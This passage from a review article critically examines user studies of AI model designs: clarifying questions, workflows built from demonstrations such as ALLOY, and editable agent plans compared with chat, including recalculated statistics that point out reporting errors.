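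The checklist prompts reorganised the short ones and also added a lot of detail. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a seven-day trip for two adults with a budget of about $2,500, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. "Generate code for user input" became a request for a Python program that checks whether a piece of text is a palindrome. Code had the largest gain of the four task types, from 4.67 to 7.83, but the short prompt gave no indication that the user wanted a palindrome checker. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that adding detail helps, but weak evidence that the three headings do.

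Ghosh also concludes that the checklist reduced effort. Checklist prompts did use fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), averaging 683 compared with 962 for short prompts, mainly because the answers were shorter. But both kinds of prompt took one turn, since nobody followed up on the weak answers. Clarifying questions took about two turns, and how well they worked depended on the model. Claude scored slightly higher with questions (7.38) than with the checklist (7.25). Grok scored much lower with questions (5.50) than with the checklist (7.38), and sometimes asked relevant questions but then strayed from the task.

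### One turn, after 36 questions

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) presents PAWNI, a system that asks far more questions. The user types a rough request, and PAWNI searches the web for good practice on that kind of task. It then compares the request with a list of 18 elements, such as goal, audience and constraints, and asks multiple-choice questions about what is missing. Next, it drafts an answer, has four LLMs criticise the draft, and uses their comments to write a long prompt, which the user pastes into an ordinary chatbot.

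Four people tried PAWNI, each with a different chatbot and a different task, such as planning a 30-day trip around Europe or designing a course on quantum computing. On the first day they used the chatbot alone and needed between 1 and 12 turns to get a result they were happy with. On the second day they did the same task with PAWNI, and all four needed one turn, not counting the conversation with PAWNI, in which they faced an average of 36 questions over three to five rounds. The whole process took 46.5 minutes on average, versus 44.0 minutes without PAWNI, and three of the four took longer with it.

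All four participants still reported less workload with PAWNI, and the average NASA-TLX score fell from 39.6 to 21.7. Mental demand fell from 47.5 to 27.5. Physical demand fell even more, from 57.5 to 35.0, which is strange for a typing task, although participants wore a cap of electrodes on both days to record brain activity. An index of mental effort based on those recordings fell for three participants and rose for the fourth.

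Sankar and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and say that using PAWNI second made the test harder for PAWNI because participants already knew the task. It seems more likely that this made the test easier, because someone who has already spent a session on a task can answer questions about it much better. The amount of information also differed. Participants wrote an average of 538 words on the first day, while PAWNI's prompts averaged 2,251.

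In one of the four sessions, the request for the European trip contained a constraint that was impossible to meet, and two of the five rounds of questions went into resolving it. With a template, the user would have had to spot the problem alone.

### Users check less after answering questions

The best evidence on clarifying questions comes from a much larger experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendation, and the other half went straight to the recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, which the researchers had prepared in advance with LLMs. Two of the three broke a requirement visible on the screen. For example, the user needed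 a lock within a week, and the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied than the other group (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt that the assistant understood them better (5.4, compared with 4.9). They were also less careful. They spent 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. Ratings of mental demand hardly differed.

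The questions seem to have made people less watchful about the topics they were asked about. Participants accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who had just said they would install the lock themselves got a lock suited to that, and was then more likely to miss the late delivery. Likewise, if an agent asks the Chicago user about layovers and then finds a direct flight, the user may not notice that it leaves at three on Friday afternoon.

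Asking questions also made the recommendations fit people's preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a better match. Part of the drop in reading time may also be harmless, because people had already thought about the options. But neither explanation makes the late delivery acceptable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked about.

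### Turning the answers into a pipeline

The tools described so far turn the user's answers into a longer prompt or a better recommendation. The assistant in *ChainBuddy* (Zhang and Arawjo, 2025) uses the answers to build an LLM pipeline, a workflow drawn as a graph of connected boxes that send prompts to one or more models and check the results. For example, a user might want to know whether giving a model different personas changes its answer to a maths problem. ChainBuddy asks up to three questions in a form, then draws a graph with some personas, the problem, several models and code that checks the models' answers. The user can edit any box.

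An early version kept asking questions in a chat, but testers found this slow and stressful, so Zhang and Arawjo switched to the form. Designers have to balance users' patience against the information they gather. *First Ask Then Answer* (2025) proposes asking all the questions at once to keep the conversation short. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* found that models usually do better if they spread the same number of questions over several turns and read each answer before asking more. That result comes from a benchmark, which doesn't account for users getting tired of answering.

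It isn't clear how much ChainBuddy's questions contribute. Zhang and Arawjo skipped the questions and gave it 27 requests that they expected it to be able to handle. Experts rated the resulting pipelines 4.09 out of 5 on average, which meant that a typical pipeline had only one or two small problems.

In the user study, 12 people, mostly from computer science and engineering, built one pipeline with ChainBuddy and another by hand in the same visual editor. Half started with ChainBuddy, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants reported lower mental and physical demand and more confidence with ChainBuddy, but they didn't finish significantly faster. Both conditions produced an editable workflow, so the study tests the effect of assistance in building workflows and can't show whether a workflow is better than a prompt.

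Participants rated their own success about the same with and without ChainBuddy, but experts who didn't know how each pipeline was built rated the ChainBuddy ones significantly higher. Participants were asked to set up a way of comparing prompts, yet two-thirds of the pipelines they built by hand didn't compare two prompts. Only one pipeline built with ChainBuddy had this fault. Zhang and Arawjo relate the gap between self-ratings and expert ratings to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate their performance. A simpler explanation for the six people who worked by hand first is that they hadn't yet seen a more complete pipeline to compare theirs with.

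## The Alloy study of workflows built from a user's demonstration

With ALLOY, a browser extension that Li and colleagues presented in October 2025, the user does a task once in the browser, and the extension turns the recording into a workflow that the user can read, edit, run and adapt to similar tasks. Researchers call this approach programming by demonstration. ChainBuddy's users had to describe what they wanted before the assistant could draw a graph. Working from a demonstration instead should help with preferences that people act on without thinking to mention them, such as the Chicago user's habit of flying direct.

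The user study supports only part of Li and colleagues' conclusion that ALLOY "significantly outperformed prompt-based agent and manual workflows" in capturing intent, reducing cognitive load and supporting generalisation. Participants preferred ALLOY to prompting, but it isn't clear that ALLOY worked better, and nobody tried the prompts or the manual workflows on a new task.

### Earlier recorders and why their scripts broke

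Programming by demonstration is decades old. In 2008, Leshed, Haber and colleagues described CoScripter, a browser plug-in that recorded each action as a line of readable text, such as "click the Search button". Users could edit the lines as ordinary text. The plug-in also kept a small database of each user's personal details. If someone typed their phone number while recording, the script stored the name of that field instead of the number, so when a colleague ran the script, it filled in the colleague's number.

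Of the 601 employees of a large company who tried CoScripter, 54 were active users at the time of the study. Leshed and colleagues emailed the people who had stopped, and 23 gave reasons to do with the tool. Ten complained that it was unreliable, and five needed features it didn't have, most often parameters, loops and branches. Web pages also changed after people had recorded their scripts. If a script included a step to click the "Health" link and the page had no such link, CoScripter would click a random one. Adapting scripts for other people could also be slow, and one manager spent two to three hours doing it for a department of 7,000.

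An LLM agent should break less easily, because it can look at a changed page and find another way to do the same thing. That is the main reason researchers have returned to building workflows from demonstrations. *Syll* (2026), for example, stores desktop demonstrations as reusable skills and lets the agent depart from the recorded path to repair a step.

An LLM doesn't solve every problem that CoScripter had. Another seven of CoScripter's lapsed users said their jobs didn't involve enough tasks worth automating. *Motif* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) points out that programming by demonstration relies on users knowing what to automate and what the software can automate. ALLOY relies on this too, since the user has to decide to record something.

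### How ALLOY turns clicks into a workflow

ALLOY logs clicks, text selections, typed text, submitted forms and visits to web addresses. With each action, it saves details of the page element involved, such as its label and value. It ignores clicks on empty background and saves typed text only after the user finishes typing.

Three LLM agents then build the workflow, and two more adapt it when the user wants to reuse it. The last column shows what they might produce for the Chicago trip.

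| Agent | What it does | Chicago trip |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Extracts the goal, the constraints, up to three interests and all the exact values | Goal: a weekend in Chicago. Constraint: nonstop flights |
| Action | Lists the user's actions in order and groups them into phases | Search flights from Boston, click "Nonstop", open a hotel, open its reviews |
| Synthesizer | Combines both into a graph of sub-tasks and writes instructions for each one | "Find flights", "Find a hotel", "Summarise the trip" |
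| Identifier | Replaces details with placeholders | "Chicago" becomes DESTINATION_CITY |
| Filler | Fills the placeholders to suit a new request | DESTINATION_CITY becomes "New York" |

The context and action agents work in parallel from the same log. Each box in the finished graph represents a sub-task, such as finding flights, rather than a single click. Each box contains a prompt with six parts: the purpose, the inputs, the outputs, what must be true before the agent starts, the steps the user demonstrated, and what to do if something is missing. An ALLOY workflow is therefore a set of structured prompts joined by arrows.

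Li and colleagues instruct the synthesizer to use as few boxes as possible and tell it that using too many will be penalized. This keeps the graph readable but can hide the details that a demonstration is meant to capture. If reading reviews becomes one line inside "Find a hotel", the user has to open the box to check that ALLOY included that step.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALLOY mainly captures how people act and leaves out much of the context that would explain why. For example, the log would record that the user opened a hotel's reviews, but not which complaint put them off.

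Users can correct the graph before or after running it. They can add, delete or reconnect boxes, rewrite the instructions inside a box, or record one box again.

### Running the workflow and adapting it

ALLOY converts the graph into a program in which each box has its own LLM agent that can operate the browser. The program first runs all the boxes that don't depend on another box, at the same time. It then runs the boxes whose inputs are ready, and continues until none are left. With the six-step Chicago plan, the flight and hotel searches would run together, followed by the choice of flight, then the choice of hotel, and finally the booking and the list of sights together. Each agent can read the results of the earlier boxes.

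The graph can't contain loops or conditions. A user can't draw a condition such as "if no direct flight fits the budget, look at Sunday morning", although they could write it into the instructions for a box. CoScripter's users had also asked for loops and conditions.

To reuse a workflow, the user types a request such as "plan a trip to New York instead". The identifier replaces the details of the old task with placeholders, and the filler puts in new values. The filler may infer a value that the user didn't mention, but it is supposed to record that decision in a separate note.

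One of the filler's instructions could undo some of the benefit of demonstrating. Li and colleagues tell it to keep the purpose, inputs, outputs and preconditions of each box but leave out the detailed steps. That makes sense for buttons, which will differ on another website, but the user's preference for direct flights could disappear from the New York version if its only trace is a step for clicking "Nonstop". The filler also receives the original workflow, so it may carry the preference over anyway. Users would need to check, and small errors are easy to miss. In the example that Li and colleagues use to introduce ALLOY, a user asks about the Huawei Mate 60 Pro, but the updated workflow refers to the "Huawei Mate 50". This is presumably a typo in the paper, but an agent could make the same mistake.

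### Twelve people and three tasks

Li and colleagues recruited six men and six women aged 20 to 24 through social media and word of mouth. Eleven of the 12 had already used web agents. Each person did three tasks in a session of about an hour:

- The easy task was to write a social media post about a trip to Chicago, in a style that suited the platform.
- The medium task was to plan a weekend in Chicago, with sights, restaurants, a map and affordable flights.
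- The hard task was to research changes to US visa rules from official sources, news outlets, lawyers and online communities.

In the ALLOY condition, participants demonstrated the task and could then edit the workflow. In the hand-built condition, they made a workflow in the same visual editor without a demonstration or an agent's help. In the prompt condition, they controlled a single box, containing one web agent, entirely through prompts. GPT-4o built ALLOY's workflows and GPT-4.1 ran the boxes. Both models are old now, and a current one would probably do better from a prompt alone.

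Li and colleagues call this a within-subjects study because everyone used all three tools, but each person used each tool on a different task. One person might have planned the trip with ALLOY, researched visas with a prompt and built the social media workflow by hand. A difference between that person's ratings could come from the tool or from the task. Four people did each task with each tool, which balances the tasks across the group, but the study still loses much of the precision that a paired comparison normally provides.

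The preparation favoured ALLOY. Participants spent ten minutes practising the whole ALLOY process, from demonstrating a task to adapting the workflow for another. This practice also taught people in the hand-built condition how to use the editor, but it included no comparable practice in writing a good prompt. Prior experience with web agents may have partly made up for that gap. The tutorial must also have made it fairly obvious which tool the researchers had built.

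The October 2025 preprint still appears to be the only full account of the study. Jiawen Li's CV lists the paper as a submission to IUI 2026, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, but it isn't among ACM IUI's *Accepted Papers*. Li's website describes the paper as "in submission" and also lists a 2025 poster by the same four authors.

### How often the first attempt worked

The table shows how many people were satisfied with their first attempt.

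| Task | ALLOY | Hand-built workflow | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post (easy) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Weekend trip (medium) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa research (hard) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **All tasks** | **9 of 12** | **10 of 12** | **7 of 12** |

ALLOY beat prompts by two tasks out of 12. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.67, so a gap of at least this size would be common even if the two tools were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 percentage points in favour of prompts to 48 in favour of ALLOY. Both calculations treat the results as coming from separate groups, because the published table doesn't show how each person did with each tool. A study would need roughly 120 people per group to reliably detect a true difference between 75% and 58%.

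ALLOY's entire lead comes from the easy task, the social media post. On the two harder tasks, 5 of 8 first attempts succeeded with ALLOY, compared with 6 of 8 for both hand-built workflows and prompts. Li and colleagues report almost the opposite pattern, writing that the advantages of demonstration emerged as tasks became more complex and that prompts were competitive on the post. In interviews, several participants supported that account by calling prompts more straightforward for the post, but only one of the four people who used a prompt for it was satisfied at first. The study is too small to establish a pattern in either direction. Even the difference on the post between ALLOY (4 of 4) and prompts (1 of 4) isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.14).

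Hand-built workflows, which had separate boxes, visible steps and an editor but no demonstration, did slightly better than ALLOY overall. This result isn't evidence that a demonstration captures more of what the user wants. If workflows helped in this study, the benefit may have come from splitting the task into parts, and the demonstration may only have saved people the trouble of building the graph. That could still be very useful to someone who finds an empty editor daunting.

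The counts also don't distinguish failures to capture the user's intent from failures to carry it out. One user found wrong departure information in the result and fixed it by correcting the instructions in one box. Most people who weren't satisfied at first became satisfied within three more attempts, and one person in the prompt condition gave up.

Demonstrating the task may have made people harder to please. After looking up flights and restaurants for a Chicago weekend, they know what a good itinerary looks like, and may reject one they would have accepted as complete if they had only typed a sentence. This might explain why only two of the four people who planned the trip with ALLOY were satisfied at first, though chance explains it just as well. An independent check of the itineraries would not have depended on the participants' own standards.

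### The ratings favour ALLOY, with two errors

After finishing all the tasks, participants rated each condition on 7-point scales. Li and colleagues label the results NASA-TLX, but they changed the questionnaire a great deal. Their version adds items on overall experience and ease of authoring, and it has separate items for "cognitive demand" and "mental demand".

The paper reports statistically significant differences on the two harder tasks, with these averages (standard deviations in brackets). Each condition has eight ratings.

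| Rating out of 7 | ALLOY | Prompt | Published test | Recalculated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 6.13 (0.64) | 4.00 (2.07) | t = 2.77, p = 0.015 | The same |
| Ease of authoring | 6.38 (0.52) | 4.50 (2.20) | t = 2.34, p = 0.034 | The same |
| Perceived success | 6.13 (0.83) | 4.63 (1.69) | t = 2.26, p = 0.041 | The same |
| Cognitive demand (lower is better) | 1.75 (0.46) | 3.50 (2.27) | t = −2.31, p = 0.037 | t = −2.14, p = 0.051 |

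The published tests are ordinary unpaired t-tests, so anyone can repeat them from the averages $m$ and standard deviations $s$:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/8}}$$

For cognitive demand, the t-statistic is −1.75 divided by 0.818, or −2.14. With 14 degrees of freedom, it would have to be beyond ±2.145 to be significant at the 5% level, so it just misses. A p-value of 0.051 isn't much weaker evidence than one of 0.049, and the ratings still lean towards ALLOY. But this was the only result on mental effort that the study reported as significant. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in mental demand (p = 0.051), workload intensity (p = 0.085), stress (p = 0.22) or time pressure (p = 0.75).

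The ALLOY paper reports a p-value of 0.051 for mental demand, but that is the value the averages for cognitive demand produce. The paper may have mixed up the two items. In that case, one of two nearly identical questions gave a significant result and the other narrowly didn't, which is still weak support for the claim that ALLOY reduces cognitive load.

The results for ease of authoring also contain an error. Hand-built workflows averaged 5.63 (0.74), and Li and colleagues write that both they and ALLOY were significantly easier than prompts, with a t of 2.34 for each comparison. For hand-built workflows against prompts, t is actually about 1.4 and p is about 0.19, so that difference isn't significant. ALLOY gives a t of exactly 2.34 against both prompts and hand-built workflows. The likeliest explanation is that Li and colleagues ran the right tests and described one of them wrongly. If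 so, the corrected result favors ALLOY more than the published sentence suggests, because people found demonstrating a task easier than building its workflow by hand.

The three results that remain significant after recalculation are still uncertain. Li and colleagues compared ALLOY with prompts on eight ratings. The simplest correction for eight tests requires a p-value below about 0.006, and the lowest here is 0.015. The tests also treat 16 ratings as if they came from 16 people, but only 12 took part, and four of them rated both tools on the harder tasks. With eight ratings per tool, a difference must exceed about 1.07 standard deviations to be significant, so the published differences are probably larger than the real ones.

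People disagreed much more about prompting than about ALLOY. The standard deviation for prompts is above 2 on three of the four ratings in the table, compared with about 0.5 for ALLOY. On a 7-point scale, that means some people rated prompting high and others rated it very low. A version of the test that allows for unequal spread gives p-values of about 0.02 to 0.05 for the three surviving results, and about 0.07 for cognitive demand. ALLOY may mainly have spared people a very bad experience, and made less difference to those already comfortable with prompts.

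On the harder tasks, people felt more successful with ALLOY even though their first attempts succeeded slightly less often. They may have been happier with their final results, after corrections, than people who had to keep rewriting a prompt. Editing a box may also feel more productive than rewording a request, even if it takes as many attempts. Or participants may have rated ALLOY generously because the researchers had built it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean that ALLOY captured more of what people wanted.

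### Adapting the workflow to a second task

Once participants were satisfied with their ALLOY workflow, they adapted it to a similar task by typing a short request. The requests changed a weekend in Chicago to one in New York, a post for X to one for Threads, and research on H-1B work visas to research on work permits for recent graduates. All 12 participants succeeded within two attempts.

This result is the study's most encouraging, and shows that people with ten minutes of training can reuse a workflow without recording a new one. But 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, and Li and colleagues don't report how many people needed the second attempt. Participants also started from a workflow they had already corrected until it worked, so they were more likely to succeed on the variant than on the original task.

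The variants were also easy to adapt to. Nearly every step that worked for Chicago would work for New York, which has plenty of flights, restaurants and online maps.

Only people using ALLOY tried a variant, so the claim that it significantly outperformed both alternatives in supporting generalisation has no comparison behind it.

The variants also don't show whether personal preferences carried over. A participant could be satisfied with a New York itinerary without checking whether it followed the same procedure as the Chicago one. Because the filler leaves out the demonstrated steps, the adapted workflow might have succeeded because it was a good general description of how to plan a city trip. That would be useful, but an LLM could probably have written a similar one without a demonstration.

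The user also has to do the task, or a good part of it, before ALLOY can help, so much of the benefit depends on reuse. Someone planning a single weekend away would have most of the itinerary by the time the recording ended. One participant expected the benefit to come later: "I can teach the system, and later it can automate it". The study gave each person only one variant, so it can't show how soon a recording saves more effort than it takes.

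### Half-formed plans and a graph nobody watched

The interviews give better reasons to expect a benefit from demonstration than the success counts do. Several participants said they had no complete plan when they started. One described having only a rough sense of the task, but still demonstrated it and refined the workflow afterwards. People writing a prompt have to state their requirements before they have seen any flights or hotels, while people giving a demonstration can work out what they want as they go, and ALLOY records the result. This might help with triggered preferences, since a user who notices a fare with a checked bag while recording can choose it.

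One participant said that demonstrating involves "some personal value judgment" which the AI can imitate. Others liked having a draft to correct, and found it easier to break a task into boxes than to write one long prompt. One person worried that an agent given everything in a single prompt might not handle every point. These comments are not measurements, and they came from people who had just used a tool designed around such ideas. But they do suggest an experiment comparing demonstrations with prompts separately for people with and without a clear plan.

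In a survey, participants rated ALLOY's features highly on 7-point scales. The median was 7 for how well ALLOY understood the demonstration, and 6.5 for how natural it felt to demonstrate, how easy the workflow was to understand and how well the editing worked. Li and colleagues label these figures "M", but they can't be averages, because an average of 7.0 would require everyone to choose 7, and the standard deviation would then be 0 instead of the reported 0.79. The median was lower, at 5.5, for control over how ALLOY generated the workflow and for control over how ALLOY ran it. Participants didn't rate the other two conditions on these questions, so the scores don't show how ALLOY compares with them.

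ALLOY redraws the graph in a side panel during the demonstration to show people how it interprets their actions. When Li and colleagues asked afterwards, only 2 of the 12 participants had noticed that the workflow kept changing. Yet Li and colleagues write in their discussion that participants appreciated the automatic updates and often looked at the visualization. People may have valued the feature once they knew about it, or looked at the graph only after they had finished. Either way, most of them didn't use it to catch mistakes while recording, unsurprisingly, since they were busy planning a trip or reading about visas.

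People did correct the graph at other times. Before running it, they mostly changed its structure. One user rearranged independent sub-tasks to run in parallel after seeing that ALLOY had put them in a sequence. After running it, they changed the instructions inside boxes, usually because something was wrong with the result. When a workflow failed badly, they did both. Mistakes in the instructions tended to show up only in the output, so people still needed to check what the agent produced, even with a readable graph.

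### Demonstrations under independent tests

Two experiments from 2026 used automatic checks instead of asking users whether they were satisfied. They help show what a recording can add, though neither tested ALLOY.

Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks. For each task, the model received either a description alone or the description with a demonstration in one of four formats. A program then checked the finished slides. On 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", the model passed 33 without a demonstration. It passed 37 with a plain list of recorded actions, and 39 when the same actions were grouped under subgoals such as "Open text box tool". Only the improvement from 33 to 39 was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). On 42 tasks with precise descriptions, no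 format helped.

This is cleaner evidence than the ALLOY study provides that a demonstration can make up for a vague request. It also suggests that a precise enough prompt makes the demonstration unnecessary, at least when the model can already do the task. The evidence for grouping actions is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs", suggests, because the two formats' results differed by only two tasks. ALLOY's boxes also group actions, so a large effect here would have supported its design.

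The experiment provides little evidence about personal preferences. When the request was to make the title and subtitle consistent, the checker accepted any matching font size and weight, whatever the person demonstrating had chosen. In another task, the model had to add contact information to a slide with no text box. Without a demonstration, it tried to fill a box that didn't exist, while the recording showed how to insert one. The demonstration supplied knowledge of the software rather than of a particular user's preferences. Xing and colleagues nevertheless cite the ALLOY study as showing that demonstrations capture intent better than prompts, which the data can't support.

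*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in old medical and business software. The agents followed either steps that experts had written or steps that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a screen recording of an expert doing the task. They did worse with the steps from the recording. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed correctly, with no unwanted changes to files or records.

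| Agent | Steps written by experts | Steps generated from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 of 28 | 7 of 28 |

Two other agents, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, completed no more than three tasks in either condition. For each of the four agents in the table, the share of runs that left unwanted changes was the same in both conditions. The additional failures with recordings were therefore harmless, with the agent stopping or running out of time. Reintjes and colleagues ran each combination only once and treat the results as descriptive, but the drop is large and occurred for all four agents.

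The recordings showed only the screen, with mouse clicks highlighted, and had no separate log of keystrokes, so a keyboard shortcut or an expert's unstated assumption could easily be missed. ALLOY records typed text and the exact page elements that people click, so it would probably miss less. Reintjes and colleagues also used Gemini's generated steps unedited, whereas ALLOY users can correct a workflow before running it.

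## Editing the agent's plan compared with chatting

ALLOY's users had to do a task themselves before they had a workflow to correct. Letting the agent draft a plan from a short request and then editing it takes less work. In most studies that compare editing a plan with chatting, people felt more in control when they could edit. There is less evidence that they got better results, and where results did improve, editing was probably not the main reason.

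### Drafting, editing and rerunning

After editing the draft, the user can run all the steps at once or one at a time. Some tools also let the user edit a step's result, for example by deleting two hotels from a list of ten, and the agent then works from the shorter list. If the user changes a step that has already run, the agent reruns that step and the ones after it, but keeps the results of earlier steps.

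Suppose the agent has run the first four steps of the Chicago plan and chosen a connecting flight. The user then changes step 3 to "choose the cheapest direct flight". The agent keeps its flight and hotel search results, picks a new flight, and picks a hotel again because the remaining budget has changed. The user has to make this change before step 5 because rerunning a step can't undo a booking.

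In a chat, the user would type "direct flights only, please" under the finished itinerary, and the agent would decide how much of its work to redo. It might swap the flight without checking the budget, or search for hotels again and drop the one the user liked. The user would therefore have to reread the whole answer. Before designing two planning tools, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues watched 15 people analyse data by chatting with ChatGPT (*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, 2024). Of the 301 prompts, 106 were attempts to steer the AI, including 36 that corrected an assumption it had made. People lost track of the AI's assumptions in long conversations and asked for an undo button. Some typed requests such as "undo the last step" instead.

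Editing a plan can cause a similar problem. In both tools that Kazemitabaar and colleagues built, changing an early step regenerates everything after it, including steps the user has already edited. The old version stays in a separate tab, but the user has to make the later edits again. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document editor with a built-in agent that handles this differently. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them with new ones. Some users wanted to keep the old steps because their results were still useful.

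### Eighteen analysts and data with hidden errors

Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared their stepwise and phasewise tools with a chat tool similar to ChatGPT. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo, so this is an early result. For each small goal, the stepwise tool lists its assumptions and what it will do about them, lets the user edit the list, and then writes and runs the code before moving on. The phasewise tool covers the whole task in three phases: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code. The chat tool also listed its assumptions and actions, but users could change them only by sending another message.

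The 18 participants came from a large research university, knew Python and regularly analysed data. Each did two tasks with each tool and had 15 minutes per task. Kazemitabaar and colleagues altered the data so that, without help, the AI failed every task in repeated trials. One task asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products. The AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and misread the ratings column, so the participant had to notice both problems and get them fixed.

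Participants felt significantly more in control with the stepwise tool (p = 0.001) and the phasewise tool (p = 0.004) than with chat. They also found it easier to intervene and to check the result. But they didn't rate either tool as significantly easier to steer, and they didn't feel more successful. The phasewise tool overwhelmed them with information more than chat did (p = 0.008).

| Outcome | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
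|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed | 1 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Hints given when a participant wrongly thought the task was finished | 13 | 8 | 10 |

Completion rates are weak evidence for comparing the tools, because the experimenter pointed out remaining errors and let participants continue, which helps explain how they completed 101 of the 108 tasks. The number of these hints is a better measure, since each one marks a mistake the participant would otherwise have accepted. Fewer hints were needed with the planning tools, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.61). If mistakes were equally likely with chat and the stepwise tool, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 would happen about 38% of the time. Completion times didn't differ significantly either, but they are unreliable because participants were thinking aloud.

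The planning tools may have been rated higher for control because of features other than the plans. Both also let people edit the code directly, ask questions about it, and explore the data in a side panel, which the chat tool did not. Many participants were frustrated that they couldn't edit the chat tool's code, and one copied a line into a message, changed it there and asked the AI to put it back. A fairer comparison would have given the chat tool the same code editor and side panel.

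Five of the 18 participants said at some point that they still preferred chatting, and one explained, "I know exactly how writing a prompt is going to affect it." Others wanted to see a result before deciding what to change, but the planning tools made them review assumptions first. The model also sometimes seemed to ignore an edited assumption when it wrote the code, so a correct edit didn't guarantee a correct result. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceived control, and that "actual control should be measured in future work".

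### Researchers planning with Cocoa

The tasks in that study had right answers, which the researchers had chosen. Feng and colleagues instead asked 16 researchers, mostly PhD students in computer science and related fields, to bring open questions from their own projects. Participants could highlight a question in a project document, and Cocoa would propose several plans for answering it from published papers. They could edit the plan they chose, assign steps to themselves or the agent, and add or remove papers from the agent's results. In the chat condition, they used the same GPT-4o agent with the same search tools in a chat window next to the document. Each participant used both Cocoa and the chat, on different questions.

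Participants rated how easily they could steer the agent towards something helpful. The median was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat (p = 0.005), and nobody rated chat higher. This is stronger evidence about perceived control than the earlier study provides, because both conditions used the same agent and participants cared about the answers.

Both tools had a median usefulness rating of 3.5. Feng and colleagues point out that usefulness also depends on things they couldn't control, such as how much someone had already thought about the question. Nobody else assessed the answers, so the study can't show whether steering improved them.

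Feng and colleagues also conclude that Cocoa improves steering "without sacrificing ease-of-use". The median ease-of-use score was 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat, and the difference wasn't significant. But a paired study with 16 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so Cocoa could be moderately harder to use than chat.

The video recordings show more clearly what changed. The table gives the share of each roughly 25-minute session that people spent on different activities.

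| Activity | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output without acting on it | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Working on the results, or asking the agent to revise them | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Planning, or asking for a new action | 21.5% | 17.4% |

People spent about five minutes less on passive reading with Cocoa and about three minutes more working on the results. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from consuming output to engaging with it. That seems plausible, since people have to look at a list of papers to remove the irrelevant ones. But people also catch mistakes by reading. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions about their preferences spent less time reading recommendations and accepted more faulty ones. The Cocoa study didn't measure missed errors, so it can't show whether the same thing happened.

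Most of the agent's plans needed little editing. Participants made 28 edits across the 86 steps they completed, added 12 steps and deleted 4. They often changed a plan after seeing a result. One participant reran a paper search to cover their preferred venues, which led to changes in the rest of the plan. Editing the plan partway through may help with preferences that people discover only as they work, which a plan approved before any search would not reflect.

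Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, people had given almost every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. During the week, they did more steps themselves, such as reading important papers closely and working out the main idea. One participant no longer needed to rerun an early search because "I know that those papers are relevant", and worked only on the next step. Participants found Cocoa most useful for reviewing literature and for planning at the start of a project. These seven had volunteered to continue after trying Cocoa and had no chat tool to compare it with that week, so their comments show how people might use editable plans over time but can't show that the plans work better than chat.

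### When results improved

Two studies found better results than with ordinary chat. In both, though, another comparison suggests that much of the improvement didn't depend on editing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested JumpStarter, a planning tool, on ten people with goals such as moving to a new apartment or preparing for a law school admission test. The tool asks for background information and breaks the goal into subtasks. For each subtask, the user checks which information is relevant and gets a draft, such as a checklist or an email, which can feed into later subtasks. Participants used JumpStarter and ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for up to 25 minutes each. They rated mental demand at 3.3 out of 7 with JumpStarter and 5.3 with ChatGPT, and the quality of their plans at 5.9 with JumpStarter and 3.3 with ChatGPT.

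The difference was much smaller in a larger simulation. Zhang and colleagues combined 60 goals with 20 simulated users, sampled 300 of the combinations, and had GPT-5.5 score the results without telling it which tool had produced them. JumpStarter averaged 4.27 out of 7 and ChatGPT 3.75. Giving ChatGPT the background information didn't help (3.70). But the score rose to 4.05 when a single prompt gave GPT-4o that information and instructed it to split the goal into subtasks and draft all of them. That closed more than half of the gap between ChatGPT and JumpStarter without the user reviewing any subtasks.

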